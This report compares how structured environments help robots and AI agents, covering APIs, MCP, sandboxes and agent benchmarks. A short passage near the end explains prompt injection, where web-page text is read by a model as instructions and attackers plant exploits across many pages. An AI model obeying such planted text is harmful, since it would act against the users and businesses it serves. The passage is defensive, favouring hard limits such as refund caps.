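Robots can fail at a customer's site in ways their developers never saw in the lab. At a June 2026 panel reported by Manufacturing Dive, Oliver Ortlieb of Ultra Robotics described a box-sorting robot that had worked perfectly during a couple of weeks of tests. At the customer's site, its suction gripper tore the shipping label off the first parcel. Labels take time to stick firmly, and those on the test boxes had been there for weeks. Josh Merel of Fauna Robotics described a robot that could get up off most floors but had trouble on one office's rough carpet.

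The carpet and label problems may need different remedies. Fauna's engineers bought a variety of carpets to learn which ones caused trouble, a sensible approach for a robot that will visit many offices. For a single warehouse, it might be cheaper to let the labels set before the robot handles the boxes. Ortlieb expected autonomy and hardware to take a long time to reach even 99.9% reliability, so a developer who waits until the robot can cope with everything may lose the customer.

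A structured environment also has to change when the work does. Evan Beard of Standard Bots told the same panel that some customers fear that if their orders change, they will have to pay an integrator (a firm that installs and sets up robots) to adapt everything again. A fixture that would pay for itself in two years is a poor investment if the product changes after six months.

Humanoids have benefited from extra structure too. In a ten-month pilot at BMW's plant in South Carolina, a Figure robot moved more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts into position for welding in about 1,250 hours. People still had to be kept at a distance despite the robot's human shape, and BMW's account mentions additional safety barriers, partitions and better 5G coverage, according to Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*.

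The surroundings on a building site change as the work proceeds, so a builder can move some of the work to a factory. Evertiq's *Promise signs deal with D.R. Horton to expand Physical AI production* (2026) reports that the American homebuilder D.R. Horton will use the factory services of Promise Robotics, a Canadian company, for more than 1,250 homes. Repeated designs make this easier, but repairs to an old house have to be done on site.

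### Twenty years to replant an orchard

Redesign is cheapest when the owner was going to replace something anyway, but waiting for those replacements can be slow. Growers are advised to replace 5% of their apple trees a year, so converting an orchard takes 20 years, according to *Is Your Apple Orchard Robot Ready?*, a Growing Produce article from the early days of apple-picking robots. After five years, a quarter of the trees would suit a robot. If it picked 80% of the apples on those trees and could not work on the others, it would harvest only 20% of the orchard's apples.

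Trees that suit robots may also bear less fruit. Jeff Cleveringa of Starr Ranch Growers in Washington State told Good Fruit Grower, a trade magazine, that a canopy one foot thick reduced production by about 7 to 8%. With that canopy, a test robot could reach 85% of the apples, and the fruit was larger. Terence Robinson of Cornell University expected the most extreme flat canopies to yield 15 to 20% less than tall spindle trees.

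Suppose picking labour costs 20% of the value of the crop. A robot that replaced 80% of that labour would save 16% of the crop's value. If the new canopy reduced production by 7.5%, the grower would have 8.5% left to pay for the robot. If it reduced production by 17.5%, the grower would lose money even with a free robot, unless better fruit made up the difference.

Growers may no longer need the more extreme tree shapes, since the Michigan team's 2025 robot did about as well on tall spindle trees as on a fruiting wall. A grower who plants for today's robot is also predicting what robots will need in 20 years. Abundant Robotics, which tested its machine in Cleveringa's orchard, closed in 2021, but trees planted for that machine could keep bearing fruit for many years. An open canopy is a safer investment than one shaped for a particular gripper, because other robots and human pickers can pick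 from it too.

Progress in robotics is hard to predict over much shorter periods. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, the designer of a set of household challenges for humanoids admitted he had "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with cameras and simple grippers. The faster robots improve, the stronger the case for cheap, reversible changes, such as markers and movable barriers, over changes to trees or buildings.

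### Who has to adjust

Floridi worried that people would end up adjusting to machines, and the break-even calculation can easily leave out the effort this takes. Clearing the floor for a robot for five minutes a day adds up to about 30 hours a year. The robot's owner may think this worthwhile, but a flatmate who has to do the same gets less say. On the street, the burden falls on people who didn't buy the robot. Rivière and Denain report that wheeled delivery robots occasionally get stuck, sometimes in the middle of the road.

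Some changes help both people and robots. Ramps and wide doors are useful to wheelchair users and parents with prams, and many buildings had them before delivery robots arrived. At Narita Airport in Japan, self-driving wheelchairs carry passengers between floors in lifts that connect to them electronically. A good test of a proposed change is whether the people who share the space would want it even without the robot. They would usually want a ramp, for example, but not a fence across a footpath.

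A helpful change to the surroundings can still create problems for someone. Lowering a kerb to road level makes crossing easier for anything on wheels, but it removes an edge that blind pedestrians can feel with a cane. Cities often replace that edge with textured paving. A robot company that studied only how its own machines performed would not discover the need for that paving.

People also have to adjust when the surroundings are left alone. The company 1X is taking orders for NEO, a home humanoid whose owners can schedule a remote expert to supervise it during unfamiliar or complicated tasks. A stranger may then be able to see into the room, including when guests or children are there. Salvador points out that buyers need to know when an operator connects and what the robot records.

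## What APIs and sandboxes do for AI agents

A household robot has to cope with stairs, handles and cupboards built for people, but an AI agent can often choose how it uses software. An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task step by step, using the result of each action to decide what to do next. It can work through a graphical user interface (GUI), meaning the screens, buttons and forms made for people, or through an application programming interface (API), a documented set of operations that one program offers to others.

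Developers also run many agents in a sandbox, an isolated software copy of a live system. Developers can reset the sandbox, and nothing inside it can affect live systems. An API, by contrast, changes how an agent acts on the live system itself.

### Refunding an order

Suppose a customer tells an online shop that a $40 kettle arrived broken, and an agent has to refund it. If the agent uses the GUI, it receives a screenshot of the shop's administration page, clicks or types, and then receives another screenshot. The refund takes about a dozen such actions. The agent logs in, opens the list of orders, searches for the customer, opens the order, scrolls down to the payment, clicks "Refund", ticks the kettle, enters the amount, confirms in a pop-up window and waits for a message that the refund has gone through.

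When an agent handles a refund through a website, several steps can go wrong for reasons unrelated to the refund. The page may still be loading when the agent clicks, or a cookie notice may cover the button. An update may have moved the button, or put it beside similar ones labelled "Return" and "Cancel order". *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) adds that the effect of a click can depend on which window is active, temporary notifications, and settings that the application does not display.

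Through the API, the agent sends the shop short text messages instead of using its web page. It can request the customer's orders, or create a refund for order 48213 by naming the kettle and the amount. The shop replies in text, with labelled fields for the status and refund number. These labels stay the same however the web page looks, and the agent has no pop-ups or buttons to misread. The shop's software also rejects a refund request that lacks an amount.

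The API does not help the agent choose the right order. If the customer bought two kettles a month apart, a well-formed request to refund the wrong one will succeed. The agent also has to know the shop's policy, such as a 30-day limit, and notice if a colleague has already promised a replacement. If the connection drops just after the agent sends the request, the agent may not know whether the refund happened, and a second request could pay the customer twice unless the API recognizes repeats.

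As an invented example, suppose the agent picks the wrong order or misapplies the policy in 5% of cases, whether it works on screen or through an API. A refund takes 12 actions on screen or two API calls, and if any action or call fails, the refund fails.

| Reliability of each action | Correct refunds on screen | Correct refunds through the API |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 84% | 93% |
| 99.9% | 94% | 95% |

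As the agent gets better at using screens, the API's advantage shrinks from nine percentage points to one, and errors of judgment begin to cause most failures.

An API can also make a mistake more damaging. Refunding 500 orders on screen takes thousands of actions, which leaves time for someone to notice that the amounts are wrong. A short program can refund them all through the API in seconds. The shop can guard against this by only allowing the agent to issue refunds of up to, say, $50. Like AlphaGo's restriction to legal moves, this limits what the machine can do rather than what it encounters.

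### The Model Context Protocol

Every API has its own names and formats, so a developer whose agent needs a shop, a calendar and an accounting system has to connect each one separately. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is an open standard for these connections. Someone, often the service's owner, runs an MCP server, a program that offers the service's operations as "tools". When an agent's software connects, it automatically collects each tool's name, description and required inputs, as *MCPWorld* (2025) describes. The software then passes on the agent's requests and returns all results in one format.

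MCP is more like a standard pallet than a custom-made fixture. A forklift finds the same openings in every pallet, and an agent can find and call every MCP tool the same way. A fixture holds a part in a known position so the robot doesn't have to work out where it is, but an agent using MCP still has to choose a tool and fill in its inputs correctly, and the tool it needs may not exist. According to *A Decade in a Day* (2026), work around MCP has mainly made existing operations easier for agents to discover and use. If a shop's software has no operation for refunding a single item, connecting it through MCP will not create one.

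### Large gains for early agents

In 2024, agents did much better with APIs than with web pages. *Beyond Browsing* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4o on WebArena, a set of tasks on websites built to resemble real ones. One agent could only browse, one could only write code that called the sites' APIs, and a hybrid could do both.

| Site | Operations in the API | Browsing | API | Hybrid |
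|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab (software projects) | 988 | 12.8% | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Map | 53 | 20.2% | 45.4% | 45.9% |
| Shop | 556 | 10.2% | 25.1% | 25.7% |
| Shop administration | 556 | 22.0% | 20.3% | 41.2% |
| Forum modelled on Reddit | 31 | 10.4% | 18.9% | 51.9% |
| Tasks across several sites | | 10.4% | 8.3% | 16.7% |
| All tasks | | 14.8% | 29.2% | 38.9% |

One GitLab task was to count the changes one programmer had made to a project. The browsing agent opened the list of changes and scrolled, but other people's entries filled the screen. After 15 steps, it gave up and answered zero. The API agent downloaded the whole list and counted that programmer's entries with three lines of code.

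The gain depended on how much each API covered. GitLab and the map site had good documentation and operations for most of the tasks, so the hybrid gained little from its browser there. The forum's API originally had only 18 operations, and none for voting on posts. When the researchers wrote 13 more, the API agent's success rate rose from 9.4% to 18.9%. In shop administration, no operation could find or delete a product's reviews, so the hybrid used the API to look up the product's page and then deleted the negative reviews in the browser.

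Song and colleagues also examined 100 tasks in detail. Half could not be done through the APIs alone. Of the other 50, the API agent completed 33, misunderstood six and made errors in its API calls on 11.

Early agents were also poor at using screens. *Programming with Pixels* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2025) tested agents on 300 software-engineering tasks in a code editor. With only a mouse and keyboard, the best agent, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 10.2%. When it could also read files, edit them and run commands directly, it averaged 46.8%. Agents clicked beside the intended icon, or typed into a search bar instead of a file. An API avoids these failures of perception and aim.

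### Four ways to use the same shops

*MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML* (Steiner, Peeters and Bizer, 2025) compared four interfaces on 91 shopping tasks in four simulated electronics shops. The first agent used the shops' ordinary web pages, reading them as structured text instead of screenshots. The second used retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), searching an index built in advance from the shops' pages. The third called each shop's MCP tools. The fourth used NLWeb, an extension of MCP in which every site accepts questions in ordinary language and answers in a shared vocabulary, so an agent doesn't have to learn each shop's labels.

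The table shows F1 scores averaged over four models: GPT-4.1, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4. F1 scores run from 0 to 1 and fall when an agent misses suitable products or includes unsuitable ones.

| | Web pages | RAG | MCP | NLWeb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a specific product | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Finding a product from a vague request | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Finding the cheapest suitable product | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
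| Filling a cart or checking out | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| All tasks | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Average time per task | 291 s | 50 s | 62 s | 53 s |
| Average cost per task | $0.52 | $0.10 | $0.27 | $0.10 |

The machine interfaces helped most when the request was specific, and very little when the agent had to work out what the customer wanted. Returning labelled data instead of a web page does not make a request for a keyboard "suited for working with a laptop remotely" any less vague. With GPT-5, the web-page agent scored higher than the MCP agent on vague requests, by 0.78 to 0.65. In the runs with GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, the MCP agents included 330 wrong products and missed only 99 right ones. Some of the wrong products were too expensive or did not meet the customer's requirements.

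The test compared search methods as well as interfaces. The web-page agent had to use each shop's ordinary search box, while the other three agents used a newer kind of search that matches products by meaning. This may explain part of their advantage in finding specific products. The search method is less likely to explain the difference in time, because the web-page agent took an average of 23 steps per task, many of them just to fill in forms and move between pages.

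### Smaller gains for better agents

Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025) found in *OSWorld-MCP* that MCP tools helped most where agents were bad at using the screen, provided the agents could use the tools at all. They added 158 tools to OSWorld, a set of tasks in desktop applications such as spreadsheets and web browsers. At every step, agents could use either a tool or the mouse and keyboard. Installing an extension in a code editor, for example, took at least four actions on screen or one tool call.

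| Agent, with up to 50 steps | Screen only | Screen and MCP tools | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 12.8% | 25.2% | 12.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.3% | 27.2% | 13.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 13.9% | 14.8% | 0.9 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 40.1% | 43.3% | 3.2 |
| Agent-S2.5 (a system of several models) | 47.1% | 49.5% | 2.4 |

Qwen2.5-VL was weak both on screen and with tools. The agents that already did well on screen gained only two or three points.

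Offering more tools could also clutter an agent's environment and do harm. Jia and colleagues normally showed an agent only the tools for the application it was using. When they showed Gemini 2.5 Pro all 158 tools, its success rate within 15 steps fell from 20.5% to 15.5%.

OSWorld-MCP's measure of tool use counts a task only if the agent both completed it and made the right choice about using tools. Claude 4 Sonnet scored 36.3% on this measure and completed 43.3% of the tasks, so it chose well in about 84% of its successes, and most of the tasks that didn't count were ones it failed. *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) misreads the 36.3% as the share of tasks on which even strong models use tools.

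### Has the gap closed?

Agents have since become much better at using screens. According to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, the best agent in the original OSWorld study completed less than 12.2% of the tasks, compared with 72.4% for people. In August 2026, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) listed Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% on a later version of the benchmark, working without code or a structured description of the screen.

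*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) tested models from early 2026 on 729 office tasks in three business systems. The same model worked through web pages, code that called the APIs directly, or MCP tools that other developers had already published.

| Model | Web pages | Direct API access | Published MCP tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.2% ($3.29 per task) | 72.7% ($0.56) | 32.9% ($0.51) |
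| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.9% ($3.97) | 78.7% ($1.22) | 39.2% ($0.58) |
| GPT-5.4 | 73.4% ($0.43) | 73.5% ($0.19) | 38.8% ($0.23) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.9% ($0.69) | 77.5% ($0.09) | 37.1% ($0.11) |

Three of the four models succeeded about as often using web pages as using direct API access. The web agents still cost two to eight times as much per task, because they had to read page after page.

The change is clearest on GitLab, where the API had helped most in 2024. That year, GPT-4o completed 12.8% of GitLab tasks by browsing and 43.9% through the API. Bechard and colleagues reused WebArena's GitLab tasks with different checks, and their web agents completed 81% to 85%, compared with 71% to 80% for direct API access. The web agents did better with all four models, but they had some extra help from a structured description of each page and the ability to run small programs in it.

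The published MCP tools did poorly mainly because they lacked necessary operations. One agent that was asked to order an iPad found it in the company's catalogue but had no tool for placing an order, so it filed a support ticket and failed the task. The agent with direct API access formatted its first request wrongly and tried addresses that didn't exist, but it read the error messages and eventually placed the order. The size of the toolset made little difference. MCP agents completed only 12% to 19% of tasks in the system with 83 specialized tools, but 56% to 69% in another system with seven general tools for reading and changing any kind of record.

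*GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang et al., 2026) found the same weakness in desktop software. Agents were given 440 tasks in 18 applications, with identical goals, starting files and checks for both interfaces. Some agents saw only the screen. Others used a command-line interface (CLI) with a fixed set of commands for each application, and were not allowed to get round its limits by editing files directly. The best screen agent, on GPT-5.4, completed 59.1% of the tasks. The best command agent, on the newer GPT-5.5, completed 48.2%.

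The original commands could satisfy only 37.6% of the individual conditions that Zhou and colleagues checked. After the researchers added the missing operations, the command agents' success rate rose to 69.3%. This rate is an upper limit, because they used the same checks to identify the missing operations. In a sample of 80 failures by the best command agent, they attributed 94% to missing or faulty commands. The best screen agent instead failed by carrying out steps in the wrong order, stopping early or not finding the right control.

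An interface designed for machines does not always make a task simpler, because screens also contain useful structure that a command interface can lack. A menu shows which operations are available, and a dialog box shows what input is required next. When a person adds an object to a drawing, the application gives it a default name, but an agent using commands may have to supply the name and guess wrongly.

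In a November 2026 test, agents performed about equally well through a screen and through an API. For *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) built software that let agents explore simulated buildings and mark objects in 3D scans and videos. With the same model and the same operations, agents scored slightly higher through the screen on two of the four kinds of task and slightly lower on the other two, with differences of at most four points. Because Aggarwal and Welleck designed the screens for these agents, the result is weaker evidence about a commercial website full of pop-ups. The paper also cites results from the company NeoCognition in which the strongest agents did at least as well through screens as through APIs.

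Some tests still favour code or commands. *PPT-Eval* (2026) reports that screen agents completed 39% to 45% of PowerPoint tasks, well behind both people and an agent that used code. The newest model tested was Claude 4.5 Opus, which is several generations old. In *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026), command-line agents beat screen agents on 45 phone tasks and needed about half as many steps. However, the researchers had chosen tasks that suited commands, and one command-line agent ran on GPT-5.3 Codex, a much stronger model than the screen agents used. Even so, screens remain awkward for work that spans several apps. No screen agent completed more than 11% of those tasks, apparently because each screenshot showed only one app and the agents lost track of the others.

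### Using both interfaces

Many of the newest agents can switch between interfaces during a task. *CUA-Universe* (2026) tested its model on the same 244 desktop tasks with and without a command line, and the model completed 41 more tasks with the command line.

In *Hybrid Computer Use*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents code, screens and the accessibility data that applications provide for blind users' screen readers. This data lists each button and text box by name, so an agent can press "Save" without finding it in a picture. Developers originally added this structure for people, but it also helps agents, much as a ramp built for people also suits delivery robots. The data is often incomplete because applications may not label everything they draw.

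Switching between interfaces can create new errors. If the agent opens a dialog box through the accessibility data and then clicks a position from an earlier screenshot, the click may land on the dialog instead. The software therefore checks before each click whether the windows have moved. If they have, it blocks the click and sends the agent a new screenshot.

On OSWorld 2.0, which has longer tasks, Claude Opus 5 fully completed 35.2% of them with this combination, compared with 31.4% in the benchmark's official results, and cost 20% less per task. In a separate test of GPT-5.4 on the original OSWorld, removing the accessibility data lowered the score from 65.6% to 62.8%. Removing the screen did not clearly change the score, but the agent needed 12% more steps.

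Wang and colleagues also found that when agents could use either the accessibility data or the screen, GPT-5.4 used the accessibility data 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5.5 used the screen 94% of the time. In *RecreationWorld* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored highest of four models and made 73% of its calls through the screen, even though it also had a command line. Developers can therefore no longer assume that a strong agent will work best without a screen.

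### What a sandbox does

A sandbox is usually a virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer, or a container, which is a lighter package that holds a program and its files. Developers save a snapshot of everything inside before the agent starts and restore it afterwards.

The most obvious benefit of a sandbox is that an agent's mistakes do little damage. If an agent deletes every order in a copy of an online shop, nobody is harmed, and restoring a snapshot brings the orders back. This protection only works if the copy is isolated from the shop's real systems. If it can still reach the real payment system, a practice refund pays out real money.

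Resets also allow an agent to practise. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and developers adjust it to favour whatever worked. A sandbox can start every attempt from the same point, so an agent can refund the same kettle a thousand times, which a live shop could not allow. Aggarwal and Welleck consider this training one of the main reasons agents became good at using screens, so sandboxes have probably helped reduce the advantage of APIs over screens.

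A fence keeps unforeseen situations away from a robot while it works, but a sandbox keeps them away from an agent only while it practises. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a shop receives 5,000 kinds of refund request and its sandbox contains the 200 most common, which make up 97% of all requests. Even if the agent learns to handle those 200 perfectly over a million practice runs, 3% of live requests will be of a kind it has never practised.

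An agent can do some jobs almost entirely inside a sandbox. A programming agent, for example, can change a copy of a program and run its tests there. It may still meet unfamiliar problems, but a person can review the result and has a chance to catch mistakes before any customer uses it. Other jobs have to take effect outside the sandbox, such as issuing a refund, which doesn't help the customer until the money reaches a real bank account.

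### How to build a resettable test

Researchers also use sandboxes to compare agents, since every agent can start from exactly the same state. A builder who wanted to test refunds could proceed as follows:

1. Install the shop's software in a container and fill it with invented customers, products and orders.
2. Save a snapshot.
3. Write an instruction, such as "Refund Ana Ruiz for the broken kettle", and make sure that only one order fits.
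4. Write a program that inspects the shop's database afterwards. The agent passes if that order has a single refund of $40 and no other order has changed.
5. Let the agent take a fixed number of steps, run the check and restore the snapshot.

The check covers only the final state, so the agent can get there through either the screen or the API. *Programming with Pixels* describes an environment that runs a code editor and a small operating system in a container. One program turns the agent's choices into mouse movements and key presses, and another takes screenshots. Researchers can pause the environment or return it to an earlier state, and they can run many copies at once because each has its own files.

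Each stage of building a sandbox leaves out some of the variety of live work. Builders can copy only software they can run themselves. WebArena's forum lacks many of Reddit's features, and OSWorld-MCP leaves out eight of the original OSWorld tasks that used Google Drive, which its owner can change at any time. The data also does not change. Steiner and colleagues filled their shops with 4,421 offers collected from the web in October 2024, whereas a real shop can change a price or sell out while an agent is comparing products.

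An automatic check needs a definite right answer, so builders tend to avoid requests that reasonable people would handle differently. A customer who says their kettle is "a bit loud" might deserve a refund, a replacement or an apology, and a database query can't determine which.

Researchers exclude still more tasks to make comparisons fair. Zhou and colleagues dropped tasks whose outcome depended on one interface, since including them would have favoured one kind of agent. But in a real office, some operations exist only on the screen or only as commands, and the choice of interface matters most for those. *CUA-Universe* likewise left tasks involving several applications out of its 244-task comparison.

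Even these simplified tests contain mistakes. Epoch AI found serious errors in about 10% of OSWorld's tasks, a rate it considers normal for a benchmark. It also warns that scores may differ because the tasks changed, or because some agents are better at coding or interpreting unclear instructions, rather than at using a screen. A gap of a few points between two agents is hard to interpret if they were tested on different versions. Comparisons such as Zhou and colleagues' are more reliable because both kinds of agent faced the same tasks, including any faulty ones.

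The refund test also assumes that nothing else affects the shop while the agent works. In a live shop, a colleague may edit the same order, the agent's login may expire halfway through, or the bank may hold the payment for a fraud check. A builder can add any of these complications to the copy, but only after someone has thought of them.

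## Whether software gives AI agents the advantage by default

Warehouse owners pay for flat floors, standard shelves and fences. An AI agent usually works with software that other people have already put in order, so it may get a structured environment for nothing. In that case, agents should meet far fewer edge cases than cars and household robots do. The argument has four premises:

1. Software offers discrete, documented operations, such as refunding an order.
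2. Developers can copy and reset software, so agents can practise rare cases.
3. Live systems resemble the copies that agents practised on.
4. Whatever still varies is minor.

Each premise is true of some software and false of other software, so the conclusion depends on the job.

### The comparison with self-driving cars

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, expects agents to spread gradually, as self-driving cars did. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Karpathy recalled a faultless ride in a Waymo car in about 2014. The car still needed years of work, although it had seemed close to a finished product. Karpathy calls that work a "march of nines", because getting from 90% to 99% reliability takes about as much effort as getting from 99% to 99.9%. By this rule, a demonstration that succeeds 90% of the time represents about a fifth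 of the work needed to reach 99.999%.

Koopman's model of surprises produces the same pattern if every kind of surprise is equally rare. Each tenfold cut in the failure rate then takes about 230 million test miles if there are 100 kinds of surprise, and about 230 billion if there are 100,000. If some kinds are rarer than others, later tenfold cuts take more miles than earlier ones.

Patel raised a common objection to the comparison with self-driving cars, arguing that much of the time spent on cars went into basic perception and common sense, which language models now bring to any new job. Moving an agent into a new field might then be like opening a robotaxi service in another city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years. Another copy of a model also costs far less than another car. Karpathy agreed about the cost, calling bits "a million times easier" than anything physical, but doubted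 that models bring that much understanding to new jobs, since they still made many mistakes.

Patel's common-sense point is about the model, while the four premises are about its environment. Both predict fast progress, so fast progress alone cannot show which is right.

### Services that shut agents out

Many services have no API. A dentist, for example, may take bookings only through a web page. This is a weaker objection than it was in 2024, since three of the four early-2026 models that Bechard and colleagues tested did about as well on web pages as through APIs. But operating professional software, such as 3D design programs, was still among agents' weakest skills in mid-2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

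A website owner's refusal to let agents in is harder to overcome. Karpathy asked what the software equivalent would be of "people putting a cone on a Waymo", a trick that protesters in San Francisco used to immobilize robotaxis. Many websites use puzzles designed to keep automated programs out, send login codes to a person's phone, or forbid automated access in their terms of service. A more capable agent might solve the puzzles, but it would still lack permission. In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over a browser whose agent shopped on Amazon's site for customers. Owners may have good reasons to refuse, since agents can buy up concert tickets or overload a server, and they don't look at advertisements.

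Kiva's customers owned both the robots and the warehouse floor. Similarly, a company that runs agents on its own accounts and databases can add whatever operations the agents need. But an agent that books travel or compares prices works on sites that other people own, much as a robotaxi drives on public roads.

### Practising rare cases

There is a strong case that AI agents can practice rare situations more easily than robots can. Suppose one kind of refund request arises once in 100,000 requests. A shop that gets 1,000 requests a day would see it about once every 100 days, but an agent in a sandbox can attempt it a thousand times in an afternoon. Robotaxis can't practice for floods this way, because nobody can stage a thousand real ones.

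Karpathy, quoted on Simon Willison's blog (2025), gave three conditions for this kind of practice. The environment must be resettable, efficient enough to allow many attempts, and "rewardable", which means that something can score each attempt. Formal proof meets all three. A proof assistant such as Lean checks every step mechanically, and the rules of logic don't change between practice and use. Automatic tests also check a program quickly, though a faulty program can sometimes pass them.

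Developers have made heavy use of automatic checks to train language models. In a year-end review quoted by Willison (2025), Karpathy described this kind of training, on tasks such as mathematics and programming puzzles, as a major new stage in building the models in 2025. The models learned to break problems into intermediate steps without anyone showing them how. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists formalizing mathematical proofs among the routine research tasks the model is used for.

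In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei generalizes from such progress that AI will solve tasks that are easy to verify. Wei points out that most AI benchmarks so far have been easy to verify and that AI has solved them, but also that benchmarks without this property would struggle to become popular. Researchers have therefore collected little evidence about tasks that are hard to verify, so the benchmark record cannot show how much ease of verification mattered.

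A copy also includes only the cases its builders knew about. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) recommends generating variations by renaming data fields, reordering responses and making tools fail at random. This can produce new combinations, but only of elements someone has already listed.

Developers can also add each live failure to the sandbox and train every copy of the agent on it, so the same surprise need not cause harm twice. This is much faster than rebuilding a road accident on a test track. But it doesn't help developers find new failures sooner, so if there are 100,000 kinds of surprise, customers will still encounter most of them before developers can fix them.

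### Changing and hostile systems

Live systems stop matching their copies as companies move databases, rename fields and withdraw old versions of their APIs. Even test builders have trouble keeping up. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, checked the public tasks in GDPval, OpenAI's collection of office work, and found two that depended on web sources that were no longer accessible.

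Small changes to software usually do little harm to an agent's performance. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks, one of airline customer-service requests and one of general research tasks. They injected API, login and tool faults with a probability of 20%, and in separate runs changed the names and formats of the data. Most models did almost as well as before. An agent that finds "order_date" where it expected "date" can usually work out what changed, whereas a robot whose charging-station marker has moved will drive to the wrong wall. The researchers caution that they covered only some of the changes agents meet in practice. A new approval step or a removed operation would be a harder test.

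Some web pages also contain text written to mislead agents. A language model receives both its user's instructions and the page's contents as text, so it may treat a sentence on the page as an instruction. Attackers can use this to make rare situations more common. Floods don't become more frequent because cars fail to recognize them, but an attacker who finds a weakness that ordinary pages would expose once in a million visits can put text that exploits it on thousands of pages.

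Rabanser and colleagues did not test deliberate attacks, so their reassuring results do not apply to such attacks. Developers can train agents on the tricks they know, but attackers have a reason to look for new ones. Limits on what the agent can do are more dependable than this training. For example, if a shop caps its agent's refunds at $50, the cap holds no matter what the agent has read.

### Vague requests and inconsistent agents

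People phrase the same request in many ways. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan". They had a language model write five versions of each instruction with the same meaning, and found that the rewording hurt some models much more than broken tools did. The newest models handled it only modestly better. Programmers can't standardize what customers type without replacing the conversation with a form.

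Customers also change their minds, leave out the one fact that matters, or stop replying. A colleague may approve a payment on Monday and deny it on Tuesday. Builders can have a second language model play the customer, but these simulated customers vary only as much as that model's output does.

The agent itself is another source of variation. Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times under identical conditions, and found that agents often failed at tasks they had completed on another run. Their measure of consistency is the average over all tasks of

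(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs in which the agent completes a given task. Imagine two agents that both succeed 80% of the time. If one always completes the same four-fifths of the tasks and always fails the rest, it scores 1. If the other has an 80% chance on every task, it scores 0.36. A company can find out what the consistent agent fails at and give those tasks to people, much as Amazon sends people the items that Vulcan cannot grip. With the inconsistent agent, there is no set of safe tasks to select.

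Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability improved moderately on the airline requests and hardly at all on the research tasks. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the difference may arise because the airline setting is more structured, which would support the case for structure, but they say task difficulty may also explain it. The airline result comes from only 26 tasks, because other researchers had found errors in 24 of the original 50.

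### The Remote Labor Index

The best evidence on varied paid work comes from the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built from 240 freelance projects. In one project, an agent has to redesign an engagement ring around a different cut of stone, and in another it has to animate a one-minute advertisement for a tree surgeon. Each project includes a written brief, the files needed for the work, and what a professional delivered. The professionals took an average of 28.9 hours per project and charged an average of $633.

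Three judges compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. In the original study, the judges agreed with each other 94% of the time.

| Date | Best agent | Automation rate | Equivalent number of projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
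| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

This is very fast progress on work that software cannot easily check, but the agents' set-up changed along with the models. Brand and Burnham report that many of the first tests had a one-hour limit and little relevant software. By mid-2026, according to the Center for AI Safety, agents had up to 24 hours, a full desktop with over 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticized each draft as a demanding client would. To separate the effect of the models from that of the set-up, someone would have to run an old model in the new set-up and a new model in the old one.

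Some results suggest that better models account for most of the rise. Claude Opus 4.5 had more software and much more time than the first agents, yet scored only about 4%. In the mid-2026 tests, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and Fable 5 scored 15.8% in the same kind of set-up, although Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project instead of $50 because it cost more to run. The original study compared two interfaces for GPT-5, which completed about four projects with a command line and two through screens, but these numbers are too small to support any conclusion.

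Anthropic's published results for two successive models also help test whether progress depends on automatic checking. The last column of the table shows how much of the older model's gap to 100% the newer model closed.

| Kind of work | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (FrontierCode 2.0) | 32.4% | 49.1% | 25% |
| Programming (FrontierSWE v2) | 56.3% | 69.9% | 31% |
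| Business workflows (AutomationBench) | 31.4% | 51.4% | 29% |
| Using a computer (OSWorld 2.1) | 83.5% | 89.3% | 35% |
| Freelance projects (Remote Labor Index) | 17.9% | 41.3% | 29% |
| Simulated robotics (RoboDojo Sim) | 27.6% | 64.9% | 52% |

AI agents improved about as much on the freelance projects, which need human judges, as they did on programming. Either skills from work that can be checked automatically carry over to other work, or developers have found other ways to train for it. The robotics result comes from a simulation, which developers can reset like any other software.

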